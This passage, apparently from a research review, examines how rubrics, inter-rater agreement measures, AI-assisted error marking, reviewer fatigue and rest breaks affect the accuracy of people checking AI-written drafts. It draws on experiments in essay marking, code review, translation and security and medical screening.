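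They also replaced vague terms with things a reader could observe, removed "if so" follow-up questions and limited the items to information that a paper could be expected to contain. Agreement among the experts and AI models, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect, rose from 0.41 to about 0.60. Some of that gain may have come from dropping four troublesome items, which removed the disagreement over them but also meant that nobody checked for those faults any more.

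The same method should work when two people disagree. Two reviewers of clinic letters might answer the follow-up item differently because one counts "come back if the cough gets worse" as an appointment and the other doesn't. If both can defend their answers, the item needs rewording, but it may be fine if one of them overlooked a line in the transcript. Agreement doesn't guarantee a good rubric, since both reviewers could approve the false reason for the metformin increase.

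### The iRULER system

*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses AI to help people improve a piece of writing and the rubric for judging it. The paper sets out six design guidelines. Feedback should be specific to stated criteria, scaffolded by defined levels of quality, justified with reasons, and actionable, so that the user knows what to change. The criteria should be qualified, meaning checked for quality, and refinable as the user's aims become clearer.

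In iRULER, a user can click on a score to see why the AI chose it, or on a higher level to see why the text did not reach it. They can then request edits aimed at that level and accept or reject each one. The system gives similar feedback on the rubric itself, using a "rubric of rubrics" with three criteria: the items should measure what matters without overlapping, neighbouring levels should be clearly different, and the wording should describe evidence a reader can observe.

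In the first experiment, 48 students revised essays with one of three kinds of help. On a 100-point scale, scores rose by 30.8 points with iRULER, 23.8 with a rubric that gave scores but no explanations, and 16.2 with general AI comments. The difference between iRULER and the score-only rubric was not statistically significant on this measure, but it was on a second AI score. In another experiment, 36 people wrote rubrics from scratch. Those who used iRULER scored 86.3 on average, compared with 79.7 and 78.4 for the other two groups.

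The same AI model gave the feedback and the scores, so participants could have gained points by writing what it preferred. To test this, two experienced English tutors marked half of the essays, and their total scores agreed closely with the rubric-based scores. This agreement makes the gains in essay quality more believable, but there was no similar check on the rubrics that people wrote.

The experiments measured the quality of writing and rubrics but did not test whether people found errors. An essay can improve in content, organisation, vocabulary and language use and still contain a false claim. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that an AI can't judge truth from language patterns alone and would need outside sources. For a clinic letter, those sources are the prescription, the patient's record and the transcript.

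Some participants also found the structure tiring. One didn't know what to focus on "since there's so many criteria". In a trial where six people wrote, used and revised their own rubrics, one felt overwhelmed by judging the rubric and the essay at the same time. A review team could avoid that by collecting complaints about unclear items during the day and revising the rubric in a separate meeting.

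### How rubrics fail when reviewers tire

A rubric can record that a reviewer answered every item, but not whether they thought about the answers. The screening studies did not involve rubrics, but they suggest tired reviewers would work through the items faster.

A long run of identical answers is one warning sign, but it is weak evidence by itself, because every sound letter should get five yeses and usually the same score for wording. If 90% of letters deserve identical answers, a careful reviewer has about a 35% chance of giving them ten times in a row.

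Reviewers can also tick boxes without reading, and default answers make this easier. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, every answer started as "no" and only about 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who left the form untouched would have been right about 93% of the time. *OASIS* has a button for accepting many AI scores at once in clear cases, but a tired reviewer may start to use it for less clear ones.

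Leaving the answers blank at the start removes the easiest shortcut, which is accepting prefilled answers. The screen could also require the reviewer to type the dose from the prescription instead of ticking "yes", but a reviewer in a hurry could still copy the dose from the draft unless the screen hides the draft while they type.

These safeguards add work. If each of the six items takes three clicks (one on the letter, one on the source and one on the answer), a letter takes 18 clicks instead of the one needed to approve it. At 13 letters an hour, that is 234 clicks. A tired reviewer may start marking any nearby passage just to reach the next item. Requiring evidence only for medicines and diagnoses would cut the total to 10 clicks per letter but weaken the checks on the other four items.

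Tired reviewers may also stop reading the whole letter and look only for the passages they need to answer the rubric items. They could still catch the wrong metformin dose, but would be even less likely to notice the false reason for it.

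## What experiments show about rubrics, accuracy and effort

Rubrics could help reviewers agree with each other, catch more errors, finish sooner or stay accurate for longer. A rubric that improves agreement may do nothing for the other three. Researchers have mostly measured agreement, because they can do so without knowing the right answers. Fewer have measured accuracy or review time, and none of the experiments described here tested whether a rubric slows the decline in accuracy over a session.

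### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 AI outputs. Both fail 12, both pass 76, and they disagree on the other 12, with each reviewer failing six that the other passes. Their raw agreement is 88%, but two people who pass most things will often agree by chance. Each reviewer fails 18 outputs and passes 82. If they decided at random in those proportions, both would fail 3.2% of the outputs (0.18 × 0.18) and both would pass 67.2% (0.82 × 0.82), so they would agree by chance on about 70.5%.

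Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.88 − 0.705) ÷ (1 − 0.705), or about 0.59. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha measure agreement in larger groups, and their values of 1 and 0 mean the same.

Kappa depends heavily on how common failures are. If the two reviewers had both failed only 2 outputs, both passed 86 and still disagreed on 12, their raw agreement would again be 88%, but kappa would be 0.18. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people judged whether 90 AI responses broke a stated rule, and they agreed 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. These figures imply a chance agreement of only about 54%, so their verdicts must have been more evenly divided between yes and no than in the example. A team whose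 AI system improves could therefore see kappa fall even though its reviewers disagree no more often.

Neither raw agreement nor kappa shows whether the reviewers are right. Suppose 20 of the 100 outputs are defective, and both reviewers flag the same 12 of these and pass everything else. Kappa is 1, but both have missed eight defective outputs. Two reviewers who use the same rubric can easily miss the same fault if the rubric has no item for it.

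### Sharing a rubric

Reviewers who each write their own rubric can disagree widely. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people each wrote a rubric before grading AI answers to open-ended business questions, and their scores on one case ranged from 0% to 100%.

In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people share a rubric for judging AI-written patches, which are changes to a program meant to fix a bug. Every patch passed the test that had exposed the bug, but a patch can do that without fixing the cause. Three of the researchers each wrote a rubric for each of five bugs and used these rubrics to judge 52 patches as valid or invalid. Each then judged the patches with a colleague's rubrics.

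| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people, each using their own rubric | 0.19 to 0.39 |
| One person, using two different rubrics | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| Two people, using the same rubric | 0.53 to 0.84 |

Three raters agreed more with a colleague who used the same rubric than with their own ratings under a different rubric. They then discussed their disagreements and wrote improved rubrics. Three new raters who used these rubrics reached an agreement of 0.66 (Fleiss's kappa).

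The experiment shows that sharing a rubric produces more agreement than writing separate ones. But everyone had a written rubric throughout, so it doesn't show how well people would have agreed without one. The experiment also had no independent record of which patches were valid. And because the 52 patches addressed only five bugs, one dispute about what a fix required could have affected many verdicts.

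Raters also disagreed when they shared a rubric. When three raters used refined rubrics on a larger set of 115 patches, all three gave the same verdict on 70.4%, with an alpha of 0.60. In 15 of the 34 remaining cases, someone had overlooked a requirement in the rubric. Eight more cases came from unclear wording, and most of the rest were disputes about whether to accept unnecessary changes. Better wording would not prevent people from overlooking a requirement. Tired reviewers might do so more often, but the study did not examine when in a session these slips occurred.

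Doctors also disagree about AI answers when they apply the same written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians of whether an AI's answer to a health question met a stated criterion. Two physicians usually judged each case, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They passed about 77% of answers overall, so this disagreement rate corresponds to a kappa of a little under 0.4.

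Most of the disagreement between physicians was specific to individual cases, particularly borderline answers. The choice of criterion accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the method. Consistent differences in strictness between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts.

When the patient's question was ambiguous or left out relevant context, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. Uncertainty in the medicine itself did not raise the odds. A review team might therefore reduce disagreement by giving reviewers the patient's record instead of rewriting the rubric again. But unclear or incomplete questions also explained only about 3% of the variation, so much of the disagreement would probably remain.

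### More agreement without better judgments

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether clearer rubrics bring judges closer to the right answer as well as to each other. The judges were five AI models, so the results may not apply to people. An AI editor rewrote the parts of each rubric on which the models disagreed most, without seeing any human ratings. Han and Kim then compared the models' scores with people's scores for the same material.

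On a set of news summaries, the clearer rubric raised agreement among the AI judges, measured as alpha, by 0.069. But their agreement with human experts, measured as a correlation, changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and general chat, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard the researchers had set in advance.

When the editor instead rewrote an equal number of other clauses, chosen at random, agreement among the judges barely increased. Yet their scores were slightly closer to the human ratings than when the editor rewrote the disputed clauses, although the difference could be due to chance.

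A clearer rule could produce agreement on the wrong thing. Suppose a team replaces "covers the important points" with "mentions at least three facts from the article". Reviewers will find it easier to answer the new item consistently, but a summary could pass by mentioning three trivial facts. People might notice the problem and mark the summary down anyway, whereas an AI judge might not. A team that rewords an item because its reviewers disagree should test the new wording on outputs with known errors, as well as checking whether reviewers now agree.

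### Accuracy against a known answer

In *RubricBench* (2026), two people with experience of evaluating language software chose the better AI answer in each of 100 pairs. They were right 92% of the time with rubrics that people had written and 61% of the time with rubrics from an AI model. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

One benchmark question was how much 120,000 would yield in savings over 30 years, with no interest rate given. One AI answer was a request for the rate, while the other used an assumed rate of 3% to calculate a total. The request for the rate did better under the human-written rubric, but the calculated total did better under the AI-written rubric because its criteria covered the arithmetic.

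AI-written rubrics often contained irrelevant items and left out important ones. TICK, a 2024 method in which an AI model writes a checklist for each task, produced an average of 6.3 items per checklist. Under a strict matching rule, its checklists covered 26% of the criteria that people had written, and 74% of its items matched none of those criteria.

The two people were never tested without a rubric, so nobody knows whether the AI-written ones helped them a little or made their judgments worse. AI judges were tested without one. One model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 56.4% of the time without a rubric, 58.0% with one it had written itself and 85.3% with one that people had written. Even two human-written criteria brought it to 75.4%, far above its result with its own longer list.

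The best comparison of people with and without a checklist used ordinary computer code, not AI output. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 software developers to review 160 lines of code with two planted security faults. One could write a user's password and email address to an error log, and the other was an outdated method of protecting stored passwords.

| What reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated protection |
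|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| A request to look for security faults | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The request and a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The request and a 7-item checklist tailored to the code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints the last figure as 61%, but its count is 28 out of 41.)

Developers found security faults much more often when they were asked to look for them. Adding a checklist to that request had no clear effect, even when every item was relevant to the code. One reason may be that a checklist can't supply missing knowledge. Most of the developers who had the request but no checklist and missed the outdated protection said they lacked the knowledge or experience to recognise it.

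Checklists could still be useful. In the researchers' statistical model, the longer checklist could have done anything from more than halving the odds of finding the password in the log to nearly quadrupling them, compared with the request alone. The results also don't include a false alarm rate, so it is unclear whether developers who knew to look for security faults became better at recognising them or simply flagged more of everything.

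Even so, the experiment shows a problem with comparing a rubric to no guidance. Reviewers learn from a rubric which kinds of error matter, but they might learn this equally well from a single sentence. A team that introduces a rubric and catches more errors can't tell whether it needed the rubric or just clearer instructions.

*A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a research survey, concludes that checklists help with complex code reviews but may reduce performance on simple ones. By analogy, a checklist might be more useful for a long clinic letter than for a one-line reply.

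### Marking errors in machine translation

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have compared ways to structure a review and timed some of them. In a detailed method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), reviewers mark each error, choose its type from a list and rate how serious it is. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a simpler method, ESA, in which reviewers mark each error and its severity but not its type, then score the whole passage from 0 to 100.

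The team compared the two methods on English-to-German translations. Reviewers took 49 seconds per passage with MQM and 34 seconds with ESA. These figures are averages of the reviewers' median times. The team had no times for people who gave only an overall score, so the experiment can't show how much time marking errors adds.

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, added AI help to ESA. GPT-4 marked likely errors in advance, and reviewers could remove, change or add marks before giving their own score. This reduced the average time from 58 seconds per passage to 52. (The two papers give different times for ESA without AI, probably because they calculate averages differently, so only comparisons within each paper are meaningful.)

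In both experiments, the researchers planted errors by replacing part of a translation with random words. Each reviewer saw the damaged and original versions at different points. When reviewers had AI assistance, the researchers deliberately left the planted error unmarked.

| Method | Reviewer marked the planted error | Reviewer scored the damaged version lower |
|---|---|---|
| MQM | 76% | 78% |
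| ESA | 56% | 86% |
| ESA with AI marks | 71% | 76% |

No method did best on both measures. Reviewers who used plain ESA failed to mark many of the planted errors but usually gave the damaged version a lower score, so they may have noticed that something was wrong. A lower score would be enough for comparing translation systems, but it is less useful to someone who has to find and correct the errors. The two columns are also not directly comparable, because scores vary from one reading to the next and a reviewer who noticed nothing could still score the damaged version lower some of the time.

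Reviewers who saw the AI's marks marked more of the planted errors, which the AI had missed, than reviewers without AI help. They also became more cautious after a planted error, accepting 84% of the AI's marks in the document just before one and 73% in the document just after. But the planted errors were random words, which are much easier to notice than a wrong dose or date in a fluent sentence, so these results are weak evidence of how well reviewers catch subtle errors.

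Some of the differences between the methods may be due to the reviewers. The MQM reviewers were specialists in that method, while the ESA reviewers were translators or other bilingual people. Error counts also varied widely between groups using the same method. Two ESA groups marked an average of 0.45 and 1.00 errors per passage in the same translations. MQM reviewers marked an average of 0.53 in the new experiment and 3.37 in an earlier evaluation.

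Reviewers agreed more when they had AI marks. The correlation between two groups' scores rose from 0.38 to 0.53. As with the suggested labels in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, greater agreement does not show that people's judgments became more accurate.

Reviewers may not save much time by starting from errors an AI has already marked. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), people who checked errors marked by automatic systems took 12% less time than people who marked errors from scratch in Chinese-to-English translations, but only 2% less in English-to-German translations.

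### Whether a rubric makes judging easier

Evidence on mental effort is thinner than evidence on time. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024), students graded answers first with a minimal rubric and then with fuller ones. With the minimal rubric, some tried to remember rules they had made up. The students found decisions easier with the fuller rubrics and relied less on comparing one answer with another. The first exercise took about an hour, and the two with fuller rubrics took about an hour combined. But the fuller rubrics always came later, so practice may have made the work feel easier.

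The students also said they graded more strictly with the fuller rubrics, because these left less room to give the benefit of the doubt. Average scores on two questions appeared to fall accordingly. Reviewers of AI output who became stricter in this way could catch more errors, delay more good drafts, or both.

Other research suggests that detailed scoring is hard work. *Is GPT-4 Alone Sufficient for Automated Essay Scoring?* (2024) summarises studies in which raters struggled to absorb the criteria and found it demanding to judge several aspects of an essay. A rubric may therefore spare reviewers from having to invent and remember their own rules, but give them more decisions to make. Which effect is larger probably depends on how long the rubric is and how well reviewers know it.

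### Rubrics and time on task

A rubric did not keep scores steady in an experiment on essay marking. For *The effect of raters fatigue on scoring EFL writing tasks*, Mahshanian and Shahnazari (2020) asked four experienced teachers of English as a foreign language to mark 28 student essays without a break, which took about three hours. The rubric covered six features, including organisation, grammar and vocabulary. The teachers commented on each essay and gave it an overall score from 0 to 9.

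The average score rose from 4.69 for the first four essays marked to 7.00 for the last four, while the average number of comments per essay fell from 21.6 to 14.3. Differences in essay quality can't explain the change, because two teachers marked the essays in one order and two in the reverse order, so the same eight essays filled the first four and last four positions across the four teachers. All four teachers said they felt tired and scored faster than normal, and three said they became more lenient.

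Even with a guide in front of them, the teachers wrote about a third fewer comments on the same essays when these came last. A similar drop in corrections to an AI draft could leave faults in the text. But the experiment had no correct scores to compare against, so the teachers may have been too harsh at the beginning instead of too generous at the end. The sample was also small, with only four teachers, and their scores rose unevenly. The average stayed near 5 for the first 16 essays, jumped to 6.72 for the next four and fell back to 5.66 before the final rise.

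The experiment can't show whether the guide slowed the drift, because all the teachers used one. Mahshanian and Shahnazari describe an earlier study by Drave in which three raters marked essays on a screen for four hours without a rubric. Those raters also said they were tired, but their scores showed no sign of it. This difference doesn't show that rubrics make fatigue worse, because the tasks were too different. Drave's raters only had to give a number from 1 to 5, while the teachers also had to write detailed comments by hand. The shift-length experiment with raters of the TOEFL speaking test measured accuracy but did not compare rubrics.

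The translation experiments offer a little evidence about people checking AI output. Zouhar and colleagues found that reviewers changed the AI's marks about as often at the end of the task as at the beginning, and took this as evidence that reviewers had not come to trust the AI too much. But many of these changes only moved a mark or altered its severity, so a steady number of changes doesn't prove that reviewers kept finding errors. In the related experiment by Kocmi and colleagues, reviewers took breaks that lasted from minutes to hours, so their progress through the task is a poor measure of how long they had been working.

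A study of medical diagnosis, *Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration*, came closer to testing whether a checklist's benefit lasts. Some participants used a checklist that prompted them to consider new information about a patient more carefully. They scored higher than the comparison group in the first half of a 30-minute test, but not in the second half.

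The researchers suspected time pressure more than fatigue. The checklist was unfamiliar and took time to use, so participants may have abandoned it to finish the test, and some said 30 minutes was too short. Similarly, if a manager introduces a rubric without lowering reviewers' hourly target, they may use it properly in the morning and rush through it once they fall behind.

No experiment described here varied both rubric use and time on task. Researchers could randomly assign reviewers to work with or without a rubric, then have both groups spend two hours without a break checking AI drafts that contain planted errors. Both groups would need the same instructions about which kinds of error to look for, since the results from Braz and colleagues suggest that instructions alone can have a large effect. The order of the drafts would have to vary between reviewers so that each draft appeared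 early and late equally often.

The main result would be the change in accuracy within each group, as well as the difference between the groups. The table gives invented hit rates, assuming that false alarm rates stay the same.

| | First half-hour | Last half-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Without a rubric | 75% | 60% |
| With a rubric that helps equally throughout | 85% | 70% |
| With a rubric that also slows the decline | 85% | 80% |

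In a real experiment, false alarm rates would probably change too, so the researchers would need to compare sensitivity (d') and the criterion (c) as well as hit rates.

The experiment would also have to account for the extra time that a rubric takes. If reviewers with a rubric work more slowly, they will have judged fewer drafts after two hours, and any advantage might come from the slower pace. Giving both groups the same number of drafts per hour would prevent this, but reviewers would need enough time to complete the rubric. Otherwise the experiment would have the same problem as the diagnosis study.

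Such an experiment would need many reviewers if errors were as rare as they often are in real work. A clinician who edits 13 notes an hour sees six or seven in half an hour. If 5% of the notes contained a planted error, each group would need about 600 clinicians to review 200 defective notes per half-hour, enough to estimate a hit rate to within about six percentage points. With short items that take a minute each, about 130 reviewers per group would be enough. Planting more errors would reduce the number further, but it would also make reviewers more alert to errors than they are in ordinary work.

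## What short breaks and shorter sessions do for accuracy

Short breaks limit how long people work without stopping, and researchers have tested them in several jobs that resemble reviewing. People who take them usually feel less tired, but most of the experiments found no gain in accuracy. In some, accuracy had not fallen before the break, so there was no loss to recover. The best evidence that a work schedule can improve judgment comes from exam scoring, where raters did best in a six-hour shift divided into three two-hour sessions. None of these experiments involved checking text written by AI.

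### How a pause might help, and what it costs

Researchers explain the possible benefit of breaks in several ways, and each implies a different kind of break. One explanation is that breaks let people recover from strain. Wendsche, Lohmann-Haislah and Wegge (2016), in *The impact of supplementary short rest breaks on task performance*, argue that strain builds up faster the longer people work, while recovery is quickest at the start of a rest. Several short breaks should therefore help more than one long break of the same total length, especially if the first comes early.

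A break of a few seconds may be enough if people have lost track of their goal. Alenezi, Bindemann and colleagues (2015), in *Face matching in a long task*, describe a theory that people get used to a goal during repetitive work, and that briefly dropping the goal and taking it up again restores it. If monotony is the problem, people may not need rest, because a different task or a different room should work equally well.

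Breaks can also change how people work between them. Wendsche and colleagues cite studies in which people sped up near the end of a stretch of work, so more breaks meant more of these spurts. Speeding up is useful on a packing line, but a reviewer who hurries through the last few drafts before a break may check them less carefully.

Breaks leave less time for reviewing. In the experiments that Wendsche and colleagues analysed, the extra breaks took up 9.3% of working time on average. A reviewer whose daily target stays the same then has to work faster. Wendsche and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 125 studies in which time pressure made people quicker but less accurate at perceptual and mental tasks. Breaks also interrupt the work. Someone who stops halfway through tracing a figure across two spreadsheets has to find their place again, and people may briefly do worse after any break while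 they get back into practice.

Lijo's model of checking gives a rough idea of when a break makes up for the checking time it takes away. In that model, the chance of finding a defect depends on the checking time divided by κ, the average time a reviewer needs to find one. If breaks take 9.3% of the day and the reviewer must still finish the same number of drafts, each check gets 9.3% shorter, so κ must also fall by 9.3% to keep the chance of finding a defect the same.

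Suppose a fresh reviewer has a κ of five minutes and finds 86% of defects by checking each draft for ten minutes. If breaks shortened the checks without making this reviewer quicker, the hit rate would fall to 84%. A tired reviewer with a κ of ten minutes finds only 63% in the same ten minutes. If breaks lowered that κ to seven minutes, the hit rate would rise to 73% despite the shorter checks. These values of κ are invented, but they illustrate how the same schedule could slightly harm a fresh reviewer and help a tired one.

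### What the meta-analyses found

*Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis, meaning it pools the results of separate studies to estimate an average effect. It covers 22 samples, with 2,335 people in total, and breaks of 8 seconds to 10 minutes. The table gives each effect as d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations (not the d' of signal detection theory). Positive values favour the break.

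| Outcome | Samples | Effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| More vigour | 9 | 0.36 | 0.16 to 0.55 |
| Less fatigue | 9 | 0.35 | 0.19 to 0.50 |
| Better performance, all tasks | 15 | 0.16 | −0.04 to 0.37 |
| Performance after cognitive tasks | 9 | −0.09 | −0.39 to 0.20 |
| Performance after clerical tasks | 2 | 0.56 | 0.01 to 1.12 |
| Performance after creative tasks | 3 | 0.38 | 0.11 to 0.64 |

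An effect of 0.35 means the average person who took the break felt less tired than about 64% of the comparison group. Psychologists usually call that a small effect, but it was consistent across studies. The effects on performance varied much more. The researchers estimated that the true effect in a new study could be anywhere from −0.53, a medium-sized loss, to 0.86, a large gain.

"Performance" here includes reaction speed, words remembered, ideas produced and people's ratings of their own productivity, as well as errors. The average is therefore weak evidence of whether a break helps someone spot a wrong dose. In 12 of the 22 samples, the comparison group also had a break or free time, so many of the studies compared one kind of break with another. That could hide some of the benefit of stopping, although the effects in these samples did not differ significantly from those in the rest.

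Longer breaks were associated with larger gains in performance. The effect size rose by about 0.07 per extra minute, so a ten-minute break would have an effect about 0.63 larger than a one-minute break. But break length also varied with the type of work. Three of the cognitive experiments tested memory and used pauses of 8 to 10 seconds, while the two clerical studies used breaks of 3 and 10 minutes. Cognitive tasks may have shown no benefit partly because some of the pauses were so short, or longer breaks may have looked better partly because people were doing easier work.

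Albulescu and colleagues suggest that people may need more than ten minutes to recover from very demanding tasks. They analysed no breaks that long, so their data don't test this suggestion, but it is consistent with Mackworth's finding that half an hour's rest restored his observers' detection rate.

Conlin and colleagues ran the study whose task looks most like checking a draft. Students spent ten minutes on a clerical editing task, and some of them paused for about 40 seconds. The reported effect on performance was 3.85 standard deviations, which is hard to believe for such a short pause. Albulescu and colleagues treated the result as an outlier because it was so far from every other one, and left it out of their main analysis.

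Wendsche and colleagues found more positive results for performance. They pooled 11 samples, mostly of employees at work, in which somebody else scheduled at least two extra breaks of 3 to 10 minutes. The amount of work people did rose by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.23), and its quality rose by 0.23 (0.02 to 0.45). People also reported less mental and physical strain, so they did not seem to be making up for the lost time by working harder.

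The paper describes these gains as improvements of about 5% and 9%, based on an index that compares two groups' distributions. The 9% means that the average person with extra breaks did better work than about 59% of people without them, where 50% would mean no difference. It doesn't mean that people with extra breaks made 9% fewer errors.

The figure for quality rests on only two studies. One followed 233 Dutch employees for several weeks and measured their errors. It found an effect of 0.18, which is too uncertain on its own to rule out zero. The other involved seven surgeons and measured quality by critical events during operations and the patients' urine output. Neither study is close to reviewing, and the second is much further from it than the first.

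*Impact of Intraoperative Ergonomic Microbreaks on Surgeons' Well‐Being and Performance*, a 2026 review, reports encouraging results for physical stress and performance, but it rates the risk of bias as high for some outcomes and can't recommend any one schedule. Surgeons may also benefit from breaks for reasons that don't apply to people checking AI output, because standing over a patient strains the body in ways that reading at a desk does not.

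### Breaks for baggage screeners

*Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) tested whether the European 20-minute limit on screening helps. One group of professional screeners took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of a simulated baggage task, while another worked for 60 minutes without stopping. Accuracy did not fall in either group, and the breaks did not affect it. The screeners who took breaks reported less distress.

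*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a study in which 71 screeners did an hour-long task twice, a few weeks apart. Half of the bags contained a gun, knife or bomb in one session, and one in eight did in the other. The study measured sensitivity, or how well screeners told bags with these items from bags without them, using a version of d' that allows the distributions for the two kinds of bag to have different widths. Sensitivity rose slightly after the first 20 minutes and then held steady. The rise may have come from warming up or from getting used to the test.

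The criterion did change. After the first 20 minutes, screeners became more willing to flag a bag when half of the bags contained a threat, and less willing when one in eight did. They already knew how common the threats would be, but apparently had to experience it before they adjusted. Breaks had no effect on this shift, which makes sense if it comes from what people have learned about the queue, because they don't forget that during a ten-minute rest. A reviewer who has become lenient after a long run of clean drafts may be just as lenient after a break.

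As Buser points out, the screeners who worked without breaks had not become less accurate, so those who took breaks had no decline to recover from. The experiment is good evidence that professionals can do this task for an hour without a break and stay accurate, but it can't show whether breaks would help people whose accuracy had started to fall. In the 18-week airport study, hit rates fell only under high task load, and nobody has compared break schedules under that load. The laboratory task also had far more threats than a real checkpoint, and missing one did no harm.

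The results do suggest that a ten-minute pause does little harm to accuracy. If stopping had seriously disrupted the screeners' concentration, the group with breaks would probably have done worse.

Novices gave a similar result. Chavaillaz and Sauer (2019), in *Work design for airport security officers*, had 72 students look for guns and knives in X-ray images during a one-hour session. Some had two five-minute breaks, some had two ten-minute breaks, and the rest could pause whenever they liked. The three groups performed equally well. Everyone was allowed to rest, so the experiment doesn't show what happens without breaks, but it gives managers some reason to think that five-minute breaks may work as well as ten-minute ones.

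Half of these students also had software that could point out possible threats, and they could adjust how much it helped, but it did not improve their detection. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that such software can replace rest or that it makes rest more necessary.

### Breaks for breast screeners

Reading breast scans takes longer per case and is closer in pace to checking a document. In *Take a break*, Partridge, Taib and colleagues (2023) asked 45 specialists in the English screening programme to read 40 cases each, using a type of X-ray that shows the breast in thin layers. This took them a little under two hours. Twenty-one had breaks, typically of seven or eight minutes, and 24 did not.

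The study assigned breaks by centre rather than at random. Readers at the first three centres stopped every 40 minutes, and readers at three later centres had to keep going. One reader at the later centres needed to stop anyway, and the researchers moved them to the break group. The two groups had similar experience, but any difference between the centres could have affected the results.

The paper reports average fatigue figures of 33 for readers with breaks and 44 for those without, on a scale from 0 to 100, but calls them levels in one place and differences in another. If they are final levels, the break group's average hardly changed from its starting point of 32, while the other group's rose from 24 to 44. If they are increases, both groups finished about equally tired, at roughly 65 and 68.

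Camera recordings of the readers' eyes gave some support to the ratings. Without breaks, readers blinked for slightly longer (296 milliseconds on average, compared with 286) and opened their eyes more slowly, both of which are signs of fatigue. The groups were similar for the first ten cases and differed after that. But at the average pace, readers reviewed cases 11 to 20 between about minute 26 and minute 53, so part of the difference may have appeared before the first break at minute 40.

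Overall accuracy was 87% in both groups. The split between the first and second halves of the session is more interesting.

| | With breaks | Without breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, cases 1–20 (median) | 92.3% | 100% |
| Cancers found, cases 21–40 (median) | 92.3% | 90% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared, cases 1–20 (mean) | 85.2% | 83.4% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared, cases 21–40 (mean) | 85.5% | 86.9% |

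Readers without breaks found fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms in the second half, which is what a stricter criterion would produce. Readers with breaks hardly changed. However, neither change in the no-break group was statistically significant. Each half contained only nine or ten cancers, so a fall in detection from 100% to 90% is one missed cancer for a typical reader. The study is too small to show whether breaks kept the criterion steady.

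These readers had a median of ten years' experience in the job, and nearly half of the cases they saw were cancers. A new reviewer who sees one bad draft in twenty has less skill to rely on and less to keep them interested.

The much larger set of English screening records fits the idea that breaks move the criterion, because readers' recall rate recovered less after a short break than after a long one. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues see this as an argument against long breaks, since readers who took short ones kept their lower false alarm rate and apparently missed few extra cancers. For a reviewer who lets real errors through as they grow more lenient, the same result would favor longer breaks. But readers chose their own breaks, and those who rested longer may have differed in other ways.

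### When accuracy does fall

A fair test of breaks needs a task that people get worse at over time. Alenezi and colleagues used one in which people decided 1,000 times whether two photographs of faces showed the same person. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people had become steadily worse at noticing when the two faces belonged to different people.

Comparing photographs of faces resembles some kinds of AI review quite closely. A reviewer who checks a figure in a draft against its source also decides whether two things side by side match. In both jobs, accepting a mismatch is the more dangerous mistake. Participants set their own pace, as most reviewers do, and both photographs stayed on screen until they answered. However, faces are harder to compare than numbers, and half of the pairs were mismatches.

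Twenty-five students had a compulsory five-minute break after every 200 pairs of faces, with magazines to read. At the start they correctly judged just over 80% of both matching and mismatched pairs. Their accuracy on matching pairs then rose slightly, to between 84% and 88% around the breaks, but by the end they noticed only about half of the mismatches. Sensitivity (d') fell from 1.89 around the first break to 1.58 around the fourth, and the students became more inclined to say that two faces matched.

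The breaks did not improve accuracy, which was no better just after a break than just before it. The students also did no better overall than 25 others who had done the same task without breaks. Lack of rest does not explain this result. The first 200 pairs took 17 minutes on average and the last 200 took less than 10, so by the end the students were resting for one minute in every three.

In a second experiment, another 25 students moved to a different room after every 200 pairs. The move might have interrupted the decline in accuracy if monotony or a fading goal had caused it. Accuracy may have fallen more slowly, but the statistical evidence for this was weak, and people were even more inclined to say "match" just after a move than just before one. The rooms were very similar, so a bigger change of scene might have worked better.

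Alenezi and colleagues cautiously conclude that mental fatigue alone doesn't explain the decline. The students came to spend a third less time on each pair, which suggests that they were probably also looking less closely, and a rest gave them no reason to slow down again. They also saw the same 200 pairs five times. Repeated viewing may make two different faces seem to belong together, which would not happen to a reviewer who sees each draft once.

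With 25 people in each group, the experiments could have missed a modest benefit. The comparison group also came from the earlier experiment, so people were not randomly assigned to get breaks. Still, this result gives the most reason to doubt that five minutes away from the screen will restore a reviewer's accuracy, because accuracy had clearly fallen and the breaks were generous.

### Shorter sessions in exam scoring

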